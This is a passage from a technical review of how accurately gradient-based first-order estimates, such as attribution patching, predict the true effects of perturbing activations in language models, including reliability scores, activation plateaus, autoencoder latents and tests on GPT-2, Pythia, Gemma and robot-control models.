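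R can be computed without the full Hessian H, which would have 768² entries for an activation in GPT-2 Small. An ordinary backward pass gives g. Differentiating g·δ with respect to the activation, with δ held fixed, gives Hδ, and the dot product of Hδ with δ is the curvature needed. In Zhang and Wang's timings, this second differentiation made the whole calculation take 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as plain attribution patching.

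The cubic bound shows how closely R tracks the true error. Write E for the true effect minus the first-order estimate, and let

α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|),

which is the largest possible remainder divided by the second-order term. If α is below 1, then

(1 − α)R ≤ |E|/|g·δ| ≤ (1 + α)R.

For example, with α = 0.2 and R = 0.5, the error is between 40% and 60% of the estimate. If α is 1 or more, the lower limit disappears and the score could be high even when the true error is zero.

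The logit examples show both situations. The last column is |E|/|g·δ|, the quantity that R approximates.

| Initial logits | Fall in the first logit | R | Error divided by estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 1.66 | 1.34 |
| (10, 1, 0) | 10 | 5.00 | 918 |

In the last row, the score correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, but it greatly understates the error. The slope and curvature are both tiny there, so the remainder accounts for nearly all of the increase in loss. Zhang and Wang give a milder example from GPT-2 Small, an attention head whose true effect was 0.765 and whose estimated effect was 0.174. Its score was 1.32, but the error was 3.4 times the estimate.

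The score is hard to interpret when the first-order estimate is close to zero. If g·δ is 0.0001 nats and the second-order term is 0.001, R is 10, although the whole effect may be too small to matter. If g·δ is exactly zero, as it always is for KL divergence from the unperturbed output, R is undefined. In these cases Zhang and Wang recommend looking at the absolute error, which is at most

½|δᵀHδ| + L₃‖δ‖³/6.

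Conversely, the estimate can be badly wrong even when R is zero, because the curvature can be zero at the base point and grow along the path.

### How well the score finds bad estimates

Zhang and Wang tested the score as part of a larger comparison of first-order estimates with activation patching. The main models, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

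The first of the three tasks was indirect-object identification, the task with John and Mary that Zhang and Nanda also used, again with one name swapped in the second prompt. In the second task, greater-than, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The third task was completing factual statements. For the last two tasks, the second prompt replaced the token at position 3 with a random one from the vocabulary. The output measure was the log-probability of the correct next token.

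On 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the Spearman correlation between the score and the true relative error was 0.48. Zhang and Wang also tested whether the score could identify estimates with a relative error above 50%. They report an AUC of 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen estimate above that threshold has a 70% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen one below it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

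At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the estimates. It caught 89% of the bad estimates (recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, so checking flagged estimates finds errors a little more than twice as often as checking at random. This is useful when missing an error would do serious harm and an extra check takes little effort.

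The score seems to rank estimates poorly within the flagged and unflagged groups. At this threshold, it flagged 89% of the bad estimates and left about 69% of the good ones unflagged. If the order within each group were random, the AUC would be 0.79. The reported AUC is 0.70, so the order within at least one group must be worse than random, and a higher score above the threshold was not necessarily a stronger warning.

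The share of components that the threshold flags also varies. In another analysis of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of the components. It flagged 15% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% for Gemma-2-2B. Anyone planning to check every flagged estimate would need to count them on their own data.

Zhang and Wang also divided the estimates into quarters by the length of the perturbation or the size of the true effect. With either division, they report an AUC above 0.97 in the upper three quarters for every model tested. The overall AUC can still be 0.70 if most of the bad estimates are in the bottom quarter. For example, if 70% of the bad estimates are there and outrank a good estimate 58% of the time, while the other 30% do so 97% of the time, the overall AUC is 0.70.

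The score works worst for the smallest perturbations, even though a Taylor expansion should be most accurate there. A likely reason is that the true effects are close to zero, so even rounding error in the measured effects can be large relative to them.

The length of δ is known before any exact measurement, so a researcher can set aside the shortest perturbations and use the score on the rest. But grouping components by their true effect requires the exact measurements that the score is meant to avoid. The AUC of 0.97 in the groups with larger effects shows that the score works for those components, but not that a researcher could identify them in advance. A component with a large effect can still have a near-zero estimate.

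### Curvature in the neuron and in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps after the perturbed component, and little from the component's own nonlinearity. Their main evidence comes from MLP neurons, which apply an activation function f to an input z. They compared the local curvature |f″(z)| with the curvature of the output measure with respect to z, computed through the whole network. The whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large across three model families, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the first-order estimate with ½f″(z)δ² raised the error above 750%.

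This comparison doesn't separate the two sources of error. Let m(h) be the output measure as a function of the neuron's output h = f(z). By the chain rule, the whole-network curvature is

m′(h)f″(z) + m″(h)f′(z)².

The term m′(h)f″(z) comes from the neuron's own nonlinearity, and m″(h)f′(z)² comes from everything after it. Zhang and Wang's local measure, f″(z), leaves out the downstream slope m′(h). That slope can vary in size and sign, so f″(z) could correlate poorly with the total even if the rest of the network were exactly linear. The ratio of 2 to 66 also depends on the units of the output. Measuring log-probability in bits instead of nats would raise it by 44%.

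A small example shows why the correction fails. Suppose the neuron uses GELU, its input rises from −1 to 1, and the rest of the network is linear with a slope of 0.1. The neuron's output rises by 1, so the true effect is 0.1. At z = −1, GELU has a slope of −0.083, so the first-order estimate is −0.017, which has the wrong sign. All of this error comes from GELU, because the rest of the network is linear. Adding ½f″(z)δ² without multiplying it by the downstream slope gives 0.467, which is much worse. Including the downstream slope gives 0.032, which is too low but has the right sign.

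A better test is to compare the first-order estimate taken at a neuron's input with the one taken at its output. Replacing the input with its value from another prompt has exactly the same true effect as replacing the output with the corresponding value, because the input affects the model only through the output. The two estimates differ only in that the input estimate also linearises the activation function. If the activation function contributed little error, they should be about equally accurate.

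In Zhang and Wang's results for Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for estimates based on the neuron's input and 4.3% for estimates based on its output. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. The two groups had the same number of measurements in the larger model but not in the smaller one. For these neurons, most of the error therefore seems to come from the activation function, contrary to Zhang and Wang's conclusion.

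Their conclusion does hold for other components. They perturbed the output of each attention head just before a linear projection into the residual stream, so any curvature must come from later steps, as it must when the residual stream itself is perturbed. Zhang and Wang's second-order calculation differentiates through the whole network and so covers both sources of curvature, which is why it can work even where their explanation of the error is wrong. For neurons, however, taking the gradient with respect to the output instead of the input avoids much of the error with no extra computation.

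## Tests with random noise and sparse-autoencoder errors

Random noise is a simple way to test the estimate, because researchers can choose its length and compare many perturbations that differ only in direction. Olmo and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-2 to justify using gradients when training autoencoders. They claim that first-order estimates "strongly predict changes in loss for perturbations of moderate size".

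### The noise test

Olmo and colleagues added isotropic noise δ to activations at various tokens and measured the change in cross-entropy loss. They drew the noise lengths from a uniform distribution whose standard deviation was half its mean, so lengths with a mean of 10 would range from 1.3 to 18.7. For each combination of layer and mean length, they computed the Spearman correlation of the change in loss with |g·δ| and with the length of δ alone.

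The noise's length alone correlated weakly with its effect on loss. The first-order estimate generally did better, especially in later layers and for shorter noise. Both trends make sense because later activations pass through fewer nonlinear steps and curvature matters less for short perturbations. However, the text gives no thresholds for a "strong" correlation or a "moderate" length.

The test uses the absolute values of the estimates, and presumably of the change in loss too. Short noise vectors raise the loss about as often as they lower it, so the signed change would have had almost no correlation with |g·δ| at short lengths, where the reported correlations were strongest.

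Dropping the signs makes the correlation more sensitive to curvature. Suppose two perturbations have estimates of 0.01 and −0.01 nats, and curvature adds 0.01 to both effects, making the true effects 0.02 and 0. The signed estimates still rank the effects correctly, but without signs the estimates are tied while the effects differ. If the estimates are normally distributed and curvature adds the same amount to every effect, the Pearson correlation between signed values is always 1. The correlation between absolute values is 0.75 when the added amount is half the standard deviation of the estimates, 0.38 when it equals the standard deviation, and 0.05 when it is twice the standard deviation. So a strong correlation between absolute values is better evidence that curvature is small than a strong signed correlation, though like any rank correlation it doesn't show that the magnitudes are right.

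The comparison with length alone is less informative than it looks. Even if the loss were linear with the same gradient at every token, the Pearson correlation between noise length and the size of the effect would be only 0.51 for this distribution of lengths, because most of the variation would come from the angle between the noise and the gradient. The gradient is also larger at some tokens than at others, which |g·δ| takes into account but length does not. A comparison with ‖g‖‖δ‖, which ignores direction, would show how much of the advantage of |g·δ| over length comes from this variation in gradient size.

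Olmo and colleagues also found that the effect of a perturbation varied by as much as three orders of magnitude with its direction. Random directions alone can produce a spread this large. Among 1,000 random perturbations of equal length, the largest value of |g·δ| is typically a few thousand times the smallest, because some are almost at right angles to the gradient. The finding still supports their practical point that two reconstruction errors of the same length can do very different amounts of damage.

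The text describes noise added to MLP outputs, while the caption also mentions the residual stream after each layer. Adding the same δ to either has the same effect in GPT-2, because the model adds each MLP output directly to the residual stream. The choice matters only for judging whether δ is small relative to the vector it is added to, since MLP outputs and residual-stream vectors have different typical lengths.

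### Slopes towards real activations

Olmo and colleagues also measured the directional derivative g·u, which is the slope of the loss along a unit vector u. They compared its average size for three kinds of direction: differences between two real activations, isotropic random directions, and random directions with the same covariance as real activations. If a model represents features as directions, the difference between two real activations is a combination of features. From layer 3 onwards, this average was significantly larger for differences between real activations than for either kind of random direction.

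They took this to confirm that the linear approximation is accurate at the relevant scales, but a large slope doesn't show that. Suppose the loss changes by 0.1s + 0.1s² at distance s in one direction, and by 0.02s in another. At s = 1, the linear estimate for the first direction is 0.1 nats, half the true change of 0.2. The second direction's slope is only a fifth as large, but its estimate is exact. Testing the approximation along real differences would require measuring the loss after finite perturbations in those directions.

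It is also unclear how much of the larger slope comes from features. Real differences and covariance-matched random vectors have the same covariance matrix up to scale. If their mean squared lengths are also equal and the gradient g doesn't depend on which activations were sampled, the mean of (g·δ)² is the same for both. A gap in the average derivative can come from rescaling every vector to unit length, from the shapes of the two distributions, or from a dependence between the gradient and the sampled activations, and only some of these would suggest that features play a special role.

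### Sensitive directions and activation plateaus

The comparison of slopes followed up earlier experiments with finite perturbations. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) investigated whether GPT-2 small corrects small errors in its activations. In theory, a model that computes with more features than it has dimensions needs such correction because the features interfere with one another. They perturbed the last token of 10-token texts at the input to layer 1 (counting from 0) and mainly measured the KL divergence of the output.

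Rotating a real activation in random directions while keeping its length fixed barely changed the KL divergence until about 40°, a move of 0.68 times the activation's length. Such a flat region is called an activation plateau. Random activations drawn from a normal distribution didn't show the same pattern. This comparison is essential because KL divergence has no first-order term, so it always starts flat, even without a plateau.

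They also found that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards a random one with matched statistics. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, repeated this test with a different output measure, the distance between the original and perturbed activations after the last layer. They argue that plots of KL divergence obscure plateaus. Across 1,000 perturbations of each kind, this distance rose most steeply at an average perturbation length of 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards random ones. The targets were on average about 40 away from the original activations.

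A plateau in this distance limits the loss gradient directly. Let b be the last-layer activation and g_b the gradient of the loss there. If a small perturbation δ moves b by a distance D, then to first order

|g·δ| ≤ ‖g_b‖D.

If b barely moves at first, the loss must also have a small slope in that direction.

To see what this does to the estimate, suppose the loss follows an S-shaped curve,

2 / (1 + exp(−(s − 20)/2)),

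which rises by almost 2 nats around a perturbation length of s = 20. At s = 0 the slope is only 0.000045 nats per unit of length. For a perturbation of length 30, the first-order estimate is 0.0014 nats but the true effect is 1.99 nats. The second-order term is 0.010 nats, so the reliability score of 7.5 correctly flags the estimate, but adding the term barely improves it.

Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient on a plateau may not predict the effect of larger perturbations. They suggest that favouring directions with large higher-order derivatives might help, but don't know how to do this efficiently.

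*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* tested the estimate on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, using rewritten questions instead of noise. It used the gradient halfway through the model to predict whether a rewrite would make a correct multiple-choice answer wrong. This happened in 193 of 2,394 rewrites, but the estimated change was almost never large enough to predict it. Ranking the rewrites by estimated change relative to the original margin gave an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the original margin alone. The poor predictions could be due to curvature, but also to the estimate covering only the last token position while the rewrites changed the text before it.

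### Doubts about sensitive directions

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found a flaw in the original comparison. The direction from the current activation x towards a target x′ is x′ − x, so moving along it removes part of x as well as adding part of x′. On average, directions that contained −x changed the output more than directions that didn't.

This may be partly because the model rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so the stream's direction matters more than its length. Suppose x and x′ have equal lengths and are at right angles. Moving from x halfway to x′ covers 0.71 times the length of x and turns the activation by 45°, while moving the same distance at right angles to x turns it by only 35°.

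When *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* instead used differences between two other activations, real and covariance-matched random directions had almost the same effect on mean KL divergence. This is expected for short perturbations, because mean KL divergence then depends on the average of δᵀFδ, which depends on the directions only through their covariance. Heimersheim later added a note to the original write-up saying he had become less confident in the result on sensitive directions.

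Better evidence for sensitive feature directions comes from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who compared single concept directions with mixtures of two. They obtained each concept direction by averaging the differences between paired prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". In all six models they tested, single directions left the plateau sooner, relative to mixtures, than they would if the response depended on a quadratic form like δᵀFδ. They fitted the response with an exponent p, where p = 2 corresponds to a quadratic form and a larger value means extra sensitivity to the single directions. They found p to be about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. The effect is small. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 5% further than either one alone to leave the plateau, measured by the sine of the angle.

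These studies measured different things, so they can't all be compared directly with the loss gradient.

| Study | Perturbed activation | Output measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo and colleagues | several layers of GPT-2 | cross-entropy loss |
| Heimersheim and Mendel | input to layer 1, GPT-2 small | mainly KL divergence |
| Giglemiani and colleagues | input to layer 1, GPT-2 small | distance after the last layer |
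| *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* | mainly the input to layer 6, GPT-2 small | mainly mean KL divergence |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | early layers of six models | mainly distance at the second-to-last layer |

The evidence for plateaus themselves has held up better. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations, unlike synthetic ones with a similar distribution, lie in distinct basins, which are regions that the model's layers pull nearby activations towards. Steering moves activations from one basin to another, so a strong steering vector may move an activation out of the region where the original gradient is informative.

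### From noise to reconstruction errors

Olmo and colleagues argue that gradients should be reliable for autoencoders because reconstruction errors tend to be at the short end of the lengths they tested. However, isotropic noise is a poor substitute for these errors. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* confirmed an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes the output much more than isotropic noise of the same length. The effect of covariance-matched directions was generally closer to that of the reconstruction, and nearly equal to it at layer 6. A reconstruction error could therefore produce a nonlinear response even when isotropic noise of the same length has little effect.

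When the same study extended the errors to greater lengths, KL divergence typically stayed low and then rose more steadily. For autoencoders trained end to end to minimise the change in the model's output, it stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. These autoencoders often make large errors in directions that have little effect near the original activation, so a gradient taken there could greatly underestimate the effect of extending the error further. The noise test doesn't measure the estimate's accuracy for either kind of autoencoder. That would require comparing g·δ with the measured change in loss for each reconstruction error.

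### Gradients in autoencoder training

Olmo and colleagues built the gradient into an autoencoder called a g-SAE. A standard TopK autoencoder keeps the k latents with the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A g-SAE instead keeps the k latents with the largest scores

zᵢ + βzᵢ|dᵢ·g|,

where zᵢ is the value of latent i, dᵢ is its direction and g is the loss gradient at the original activation. The term zᵢ|dᵢ·g| is the size of the first-order estimate for switching off latent i, and the constant β sets its weight.

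Olmo and colleagues used β = 100,000. The average size of dᵢ·g was roughly 2 to 3 × 10⁻⁵ in the groups of latents they sampled at layer 7, so the gradient term was typically two to three times as large as the activation term. For example, a latent with a value of 3 and a slope of 1 × 10⁻⁵ would score 6, while one with a value of 2 and a slope of 4 × 10⁻⁵ would score 10. A g-SAE would therefore rank the second latent above the first, whereas a TopK autoencoder would rank them in the opposite order.

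Training still minimises reconstruction error, and the gradient only affects which latents are used in the reconstruction. This avoids differentiating through the gradient itself, which Olmo and colleagues found unstable and compute-intensive. However, the g-SAE needs a backward pass every time it runs, even after training.

On GPT-2 small, g-SAE reconstructions raised the loss slightly less than TopK reconstructions with the same number of active latents. The advantage was clearest when many latents were active, and it also appeared in larger versions of GPT-2. But g-SAEs select latents using the loss gradient, which depends on the correct next token, and the loss is then measured on that same token. TopK doesn't have this information, so the comparison favours g-SAEs in this respect.

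The g-SAEs also had fewer dead latents, which Olmo and colleagues define as latents that stay inactive for five consecutive batches. With 32 active latents, 34% of g-SAE latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. End-to-end autoencoders did better, at 29%, although the paper claims that g-SAEs have an advantage over other architectures in general. In an earlier version of the paper, Olmo and colleagues suggested that gradients fluctuate from token to token, which gives unused latents more chances to take part in training.

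The largest improvement was in steering. Olmo and colleagues steered with each latent's direction and measured how much probability was gained by the tokens whose logits that direction raises most. The average gain was more than five times as large for g-SAEs as for TopK SAEs, and less probability went to other tokens. At a steering strength of 50, the strongest latents were about equally effective in both types of SAE, but the g-SAE had fewer latents with almost no effect. Human raters found the two kinds of latent similarly interpretable.

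These results show that gradients can help choose latents during training. They don't show how accurate the estimate is, because Olmo and colleagues didn't compare the predicted effect of removing each latent with its measured effect.

### Ranking latents and building steering directions

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar score to already-trained autoencoders. Its method, GradSAE, multiplies each latent's value by the gradient of the logits for the model's answer with respect to that latent. It then averages the result over the input tokens and keeps only latents with positive scores. The model runs with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activation, so the base point is the reconstruction.

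Their derivation expands around the state with the latent switched off, but their method uses the gradient with the latent still on. If f(z) is the output measure as a function of the latent's value z, the derivation gives f′(0)z as the estimate of the latent's effect, and the method gives f′(z)z. To second order, the errors in these estimates are equal in size and opposite in sign. For example, if f(z) = z² and z = 1, the true effect is 1, while the estimates are 0 and 2.

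Evidence cited by Giglemiani and colleagues suggests that responses along latent directions can be strongly nonlinear. In Lindsey (2024), removing a latent had a significantly larger effect than doubling it, whereas a linear response would give equal and opposite changes. Reducing a latent's value also had almost as strong an effect as removing it, which suggests that the response is steep at first and then flattens. If so, the gradient at the original value would overestimate the effect of removal, whereas on a plateau it would underestimate the effect.

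Shu and colleagues tested GradSAE on reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly. They zeroed the highest-scoring latents at layer 9 and recorded how many answers still matched exactly. The comparison method ranked latents by average value alone.

| Latents set to zero | Exact matches, ranked by value | Exact matches, ranked by GradSAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
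| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half, about 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

GradSAE was better than ranking by value at finding latents that mattered, especially in later layers. Removing the top half of latents by GradSAE score left 9.1% exact matches at layer 20 and 6.5% at layer 31, while removing the top half by value left 73.8% and 69.5%. Removing the lowest-scoring half at layer 9 left 98.2%, so latents with small positive scores rarely had a large effect. The test doesn't cover latents with zero or negative scores. It measures the accuracy of answers after removing whole groups of latents, so it doesn't compare predicted with measured effects for single latents.

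Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, use gradients to build steering directions without an autoencoder. For a concept such as gender, they compute the loss gradient at the unmodified model's activation for the token that actually follows and for an alternative, such as "she" and "he". They then average the difference between the two gradients over many examples. This difference is the gradient of a logit difference, so it describes which of the two tokens a change in the activation favours.

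Drechsel and Herbold compared this method with contrastive activation addition, which averages differences between activations instead of gradients. Across 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, the gradient method changed the probability of the target behaviour about twice as much. They chose the steering strengths separately and allowed at most a 1% fall in a general language-modelling score, so the advantage did not come simply from a longer vector that damaged the model more. But most of the advantage disappeared when they used all layers together instead of selecting the best layer.

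The result is consistent with the first-order formula, which predicts that a perturbation of a given length has the greatest effect when it points along the gradient. It compares the measured effects of different steering directions, so it doesn't test how accurately g·δ predicts each effect. It does show that gradients can identify useful directions for finite changes, even though the size of their effects may be hard to predict.

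## Tests against direct replacement of activations

Researchers mostly use the estimate for attribution patching. They test it by comparing it with the exact effects measured by activation patching for the same replacements. Measuring these effects takes so many runs that most tests use small models, short prompts and few prompt pairs.

Nanda ran an early test of this kind on GPT-2 Small. His clean prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". He put clean activations into the corrupted run and measured the logit difference between the two names.

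These prompts differ in a single word, and attention only carries information forwards, so every activation before that word is the same in both runs. For those activations δ is zero, so the estimate and the true effect are both zero. Counting them as correct predictions would overstate the method's accuracy.

### Early results on GPT-2 Small

Nanda compared the estimates with the true effects in scatter plots. The two agreed well for the outputs of individual attention heads and for the queries, keys, attention weights and value vectors inside them. They also agreed well for the whole output of most attention and MLP layers, but poorly for the first MLP layer and the residual stream.

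The estimates are poor for the residual stream. Replacing the whole vector at the changed name before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean run, so the estimate must capture the entire difference between the two prompts from the slope at one of them. Nanda could still see in these estimates the rough pattern that the exact measurements show, in which the relevant information stays at the second occurrence of a name in the early layers and moves to the last token around layers 7 and 8.

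Later measurements support most of this. Zhang and Wang found median errors of 5.1% for attention heads and 42.1% for the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, and 4.1% and 45.4% in Pythia-410M. But they found a median error of 45.6% for MLP layer outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so Nanda's good results for the later MLP layers of GPT-2 don't hold for every model.

### Connections between components

Syed and colleagues tested the estimate on edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component. Replacing an edge changes only the input that the later component receives from the earlier one, and all other components still receive the original output. The estimate multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input.

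One paper compared estimated and true effects in a small model that completes docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside Python functions. R² was only 0.27, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.531. The paper interpreted the slope to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

The slope doesn't show this. An ordinary least-squares line has

slope = r × (s_y / s_x),

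where r is the Pearson correlation and s_y and s_x are the standard deviations of the values on the vertical and horizontal axes. Here r is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio of the standard deviations is 0.531 / 0.52 = 1.02. The estimates and the true effects therefore had almost the same spread, and the slope is near one half because the correlation is weak. Swapping the axes would give a slope of 0.51. Edges with very high estimates tend to have smaller true effects, but edges with very large true effects also tend to have smaller estimates.

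The estimates for some individual edges were much too high. For the most extreme ones, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation from its clean value to its corrupted value and found that the output measure followed a concave curve, so the initial slope overestimated the final effect.

The weak correlation is compatible with the method's success against ACDC, described earlier, because recovering a circuit only requires its edges to score higher than the rest. Suppose a model has ten edges, of which three form the circuit. Those three have true effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and estimates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, while the other seven have true effects and estimates of zero. R² is only 0.29, but any threshold between 0 and 0.2 selects exactly the three circuit edges. The real scores for the task with John and Mary separated the edges fairly well, with only six edges outside the known circuit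 scoring above 0.25 or below −0.25.

The two tests also used different reference answers. The circuits came from earlier studies in which researchers worked out by hand how the model did each task, so a score could disagree with activation patching and still match the circuit. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are imperfect. They also found that running ACDC on the edges that the estimate kept gave better results on the docstring task than the estimate alone, so exact measurements were still useful after the first selection.

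### The cost of finding the largest effects

Kramár and colleagues tested the estimate as a filter for choosing which components to measure exactly. They counted the forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest true effects, including the passes used to compute the estimates, and called this count the cost of verified recall. Perfect estimates would require only K exact measurements. If the components with the three largest true effects rank first, second and 40th by estimate, respectively, finding the top two takes two measurements and finding all three takes 40.

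The tests used Pythia models from 2023 with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were either MLP neurons or the query, key, value and output of each attention head, with each token position counted separately. The output measure was the loss on the correct next token of the clean prompt.

One prompt pair was a version of the task with John and Mary. In another, the clean prompt named Barcelona and asked for its country, and the other prompt named Beijing instead. On these pairs, attribution patching generally found the largest effects with less computation than any of the alternatives, which included measuring components in random order and replacing whole groups of components at once. Finding the single largest effect in random order requires measuring half the components on average.

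Prompt pairs that differ in one detail might make the estimate look unusually good, so Kramár and colleagues also tested a pair of unrelated texts, one about a festival and the other about rules and regulations. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on this pair. They reasonably call this tentative evidence, since it comes from a single random pair. Attribution patching also worked well when they averaged effects over larger sets of prompts, including 120 pairs built from six names.

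To compare models, they combined the compute needed for each value of K into a single score. They divided each amount by K and took a geometric mean with weights of 1/K, so that the first ten components count about as much as the next ninety. The score can look good even when the estimates rank an important component far too low. In the example with ranks 1, 2 and 40, it is only 1.6, ignoring the compute for the estimates, although finding the third component takes 13 times as many measurements as with perfect estimates.

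The misses matter in practice because, on the Barcelona prompt with the 12-billion-parameter model, many attention components with large true effects had low estimates, especially queries and keys (the next section explains why). Filtering only requires the right order, so Kramár and colleagues did not test how closely the estimates matched the size of the true effects or count how many components were overestimated.

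### Error rates in models with up to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang did measure errors in size. Their main figure is the top-5 relative error, which covers the five components with the largest true effects. It is the mean absolute error for those five, divided by the range of the true effects:

(1/5) Σ |estimateᵢ − true effectᵢ| / (largest true effect − smallest true effect).

The top-5 relative error is usually lower than an ordinary relative error. Suppose the five largest true effects are 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the smallest effect of any component is zero. If every estimate is half the true effect, the top-5 relative error is 24%, while the ordinary relative error is 50%. Estimating zero for every component would give a top-5 relative error of 48%.

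The table shows the errors for attention heads without correction. The model completes sentences about John and Mary in the first task, sentences about the years of a war in the greater-than task, and factual statements in the third.

| Model | John and Mary | Greater-than | Factual statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
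| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

Estimating zero for every component always gives an error of at least 20%, because the five largest effects add up to at least the range. The six errors below 20% are therefore better than estimating zero. It is uncertain whether the others are, because the error from estimating zero depends on how the true effects are distributed.

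The lowest error, 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task, is questionable. The task requires a two-digit number to be a single token, but Zhang and Wang note that Gemma's tokenizer splits it in two. They leave most of the results for this model and task blank. The next lowest error is 14.8%.

The estimates' errors depended more on the task than on the model. They were 15% to 22% for the task with John and Mary, and 42% to 69% for factual statements. Part of this gap may come from the second prompts, because the random token in the factual statements could disrupt the model more than a swapped name. On factual statements, errors were larger for both the 8-billion and 9-billion-parameter models than for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

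The errors were also much larger for important heads than for typical ones. On factual statements in Pythia-410M, the median error over all heads was 4.1%, while the top-5 relative error was 68.7%. Most heads have little effect on any particular prediction, so the low median mainly reflects the estimate's accuracy on those heads.

The kind of replacement changed the error too, but not in a consistent direction. On the task with John and Mary, the median error in GPT-2 Small was 4.9% when the new activation came from an unrelated prompt and 13.2% when it was zero. In Pythia-410M, the corresponding medians were 13.3% and 9.4%.

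The choice of output measure mattered less, at least for the inputs to neurons in Pythia-410M's last layer. There, the median error was 33.3% for the correct token's logit, 38.9% for logit difference and 40.9% for cross-entropy loss, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Autoencoder latents

Autoencoders greatly increase the number of components to test. Researchers have also applied them beyond small research models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted interpretable latents from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues used attribution patching to find circuits made of latents.

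Estimates for latents can be very accurate. Zhang and Wang tested autoencoders with 24,576 latents at two layers of GPT-2 Small, using 50 prompts like the one with John and Mary. They replaced each latent's value with its value on the other prompt. If the latent is inactive there, this switches it off.

| Layer | Latents compared | Pearson correlation | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
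| 5 | 2,476 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 nats |
| 9 | 2,500 | 0.9996 | 0.00067 nats |

The comparison included every latent with a true effect above 0.00000001 nats. Many of these effects may be negligible, which would lower the mean absolute error, and a few accurate estimates for large effects could produce most of the correlation. Readers cannot convert these errors into percentages without knowing the typical size of the true effects. The results are still strong evidence for these two layers and this task, because a serious error for any of the largest effects would have lowered the correlation noticeably.

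The accurate estimates for single latents are consistent with the median error of 42% for the whole residual stream in the same model. The estimate for a combined change is exactly the sum of the estimates for its parts, but the true effects don't add up this way, so the sum can be a poor estimate even when the estimate for each part is accurate.

Estimating the effects of latents isn't always necessary. On any given token most latents are inactive, and those inactive in both runs have no effect. Kramár and colleagues give the example of autoencoders with 10 to 20 active latents for 500 neurons, which leaves 20 to 50 times fewer components to measure. If the prompts are short, exact measurements may be practical.

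### Models that control robots

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested the estimate on two newer models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It altered the instructions in five ways, such as replacing words with synonyms, reversing directions like "left", or deleting the instruction. It replaced activations in the part of each model that generates movements, and measured the output using a squared error based on recorded demonstrations.

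Estimated and true effects were strongly correlated in GR00T N1.7 (Pearson 0.946, Spearman 0.972) but not in π0.5, where both correlations were below 0.1 and neither was significant. The Pearson correlation in π0.5 had a p-value of 0.49, which implies that the test compared about 60 effects. If these were independent, a true correlation above about 0.33 would be unlikely.

Some estimates for π0.5 had the wrong sign. When the instruction reversed a direction, the estimates at four layers were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the true effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. A filter that ranked layers by estimated size would have put these four near the bottom. These cases explain only part of the failure, because the Spearman correlation was still only 0.25 and the Pearson correlation 0.10 when the reversed directions were excluded.

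The two models differ in several ways, so this comparison can't show why the estimate worked in only one of them. Correlations can't show that the estimates are the right size, though the study takes the high correlations in GR00T N1.7 as evidence that both their size and their order are right.

### Ranking and magnitude

These errors matter more when someone wants the size of each effect than when they want a list of components to check. Zhang and Wang give the example of a head in GPT-2 Small whose effect was badly underestimated. On the task with John and Mary, it had the seventh-largest true effect of the 144 heads but only the 27th-largest estimate. The estimate is too inaccurate to serve as a measurement, but someone measuring heads in order of estimated effect would still find this one on the 27th measurement.

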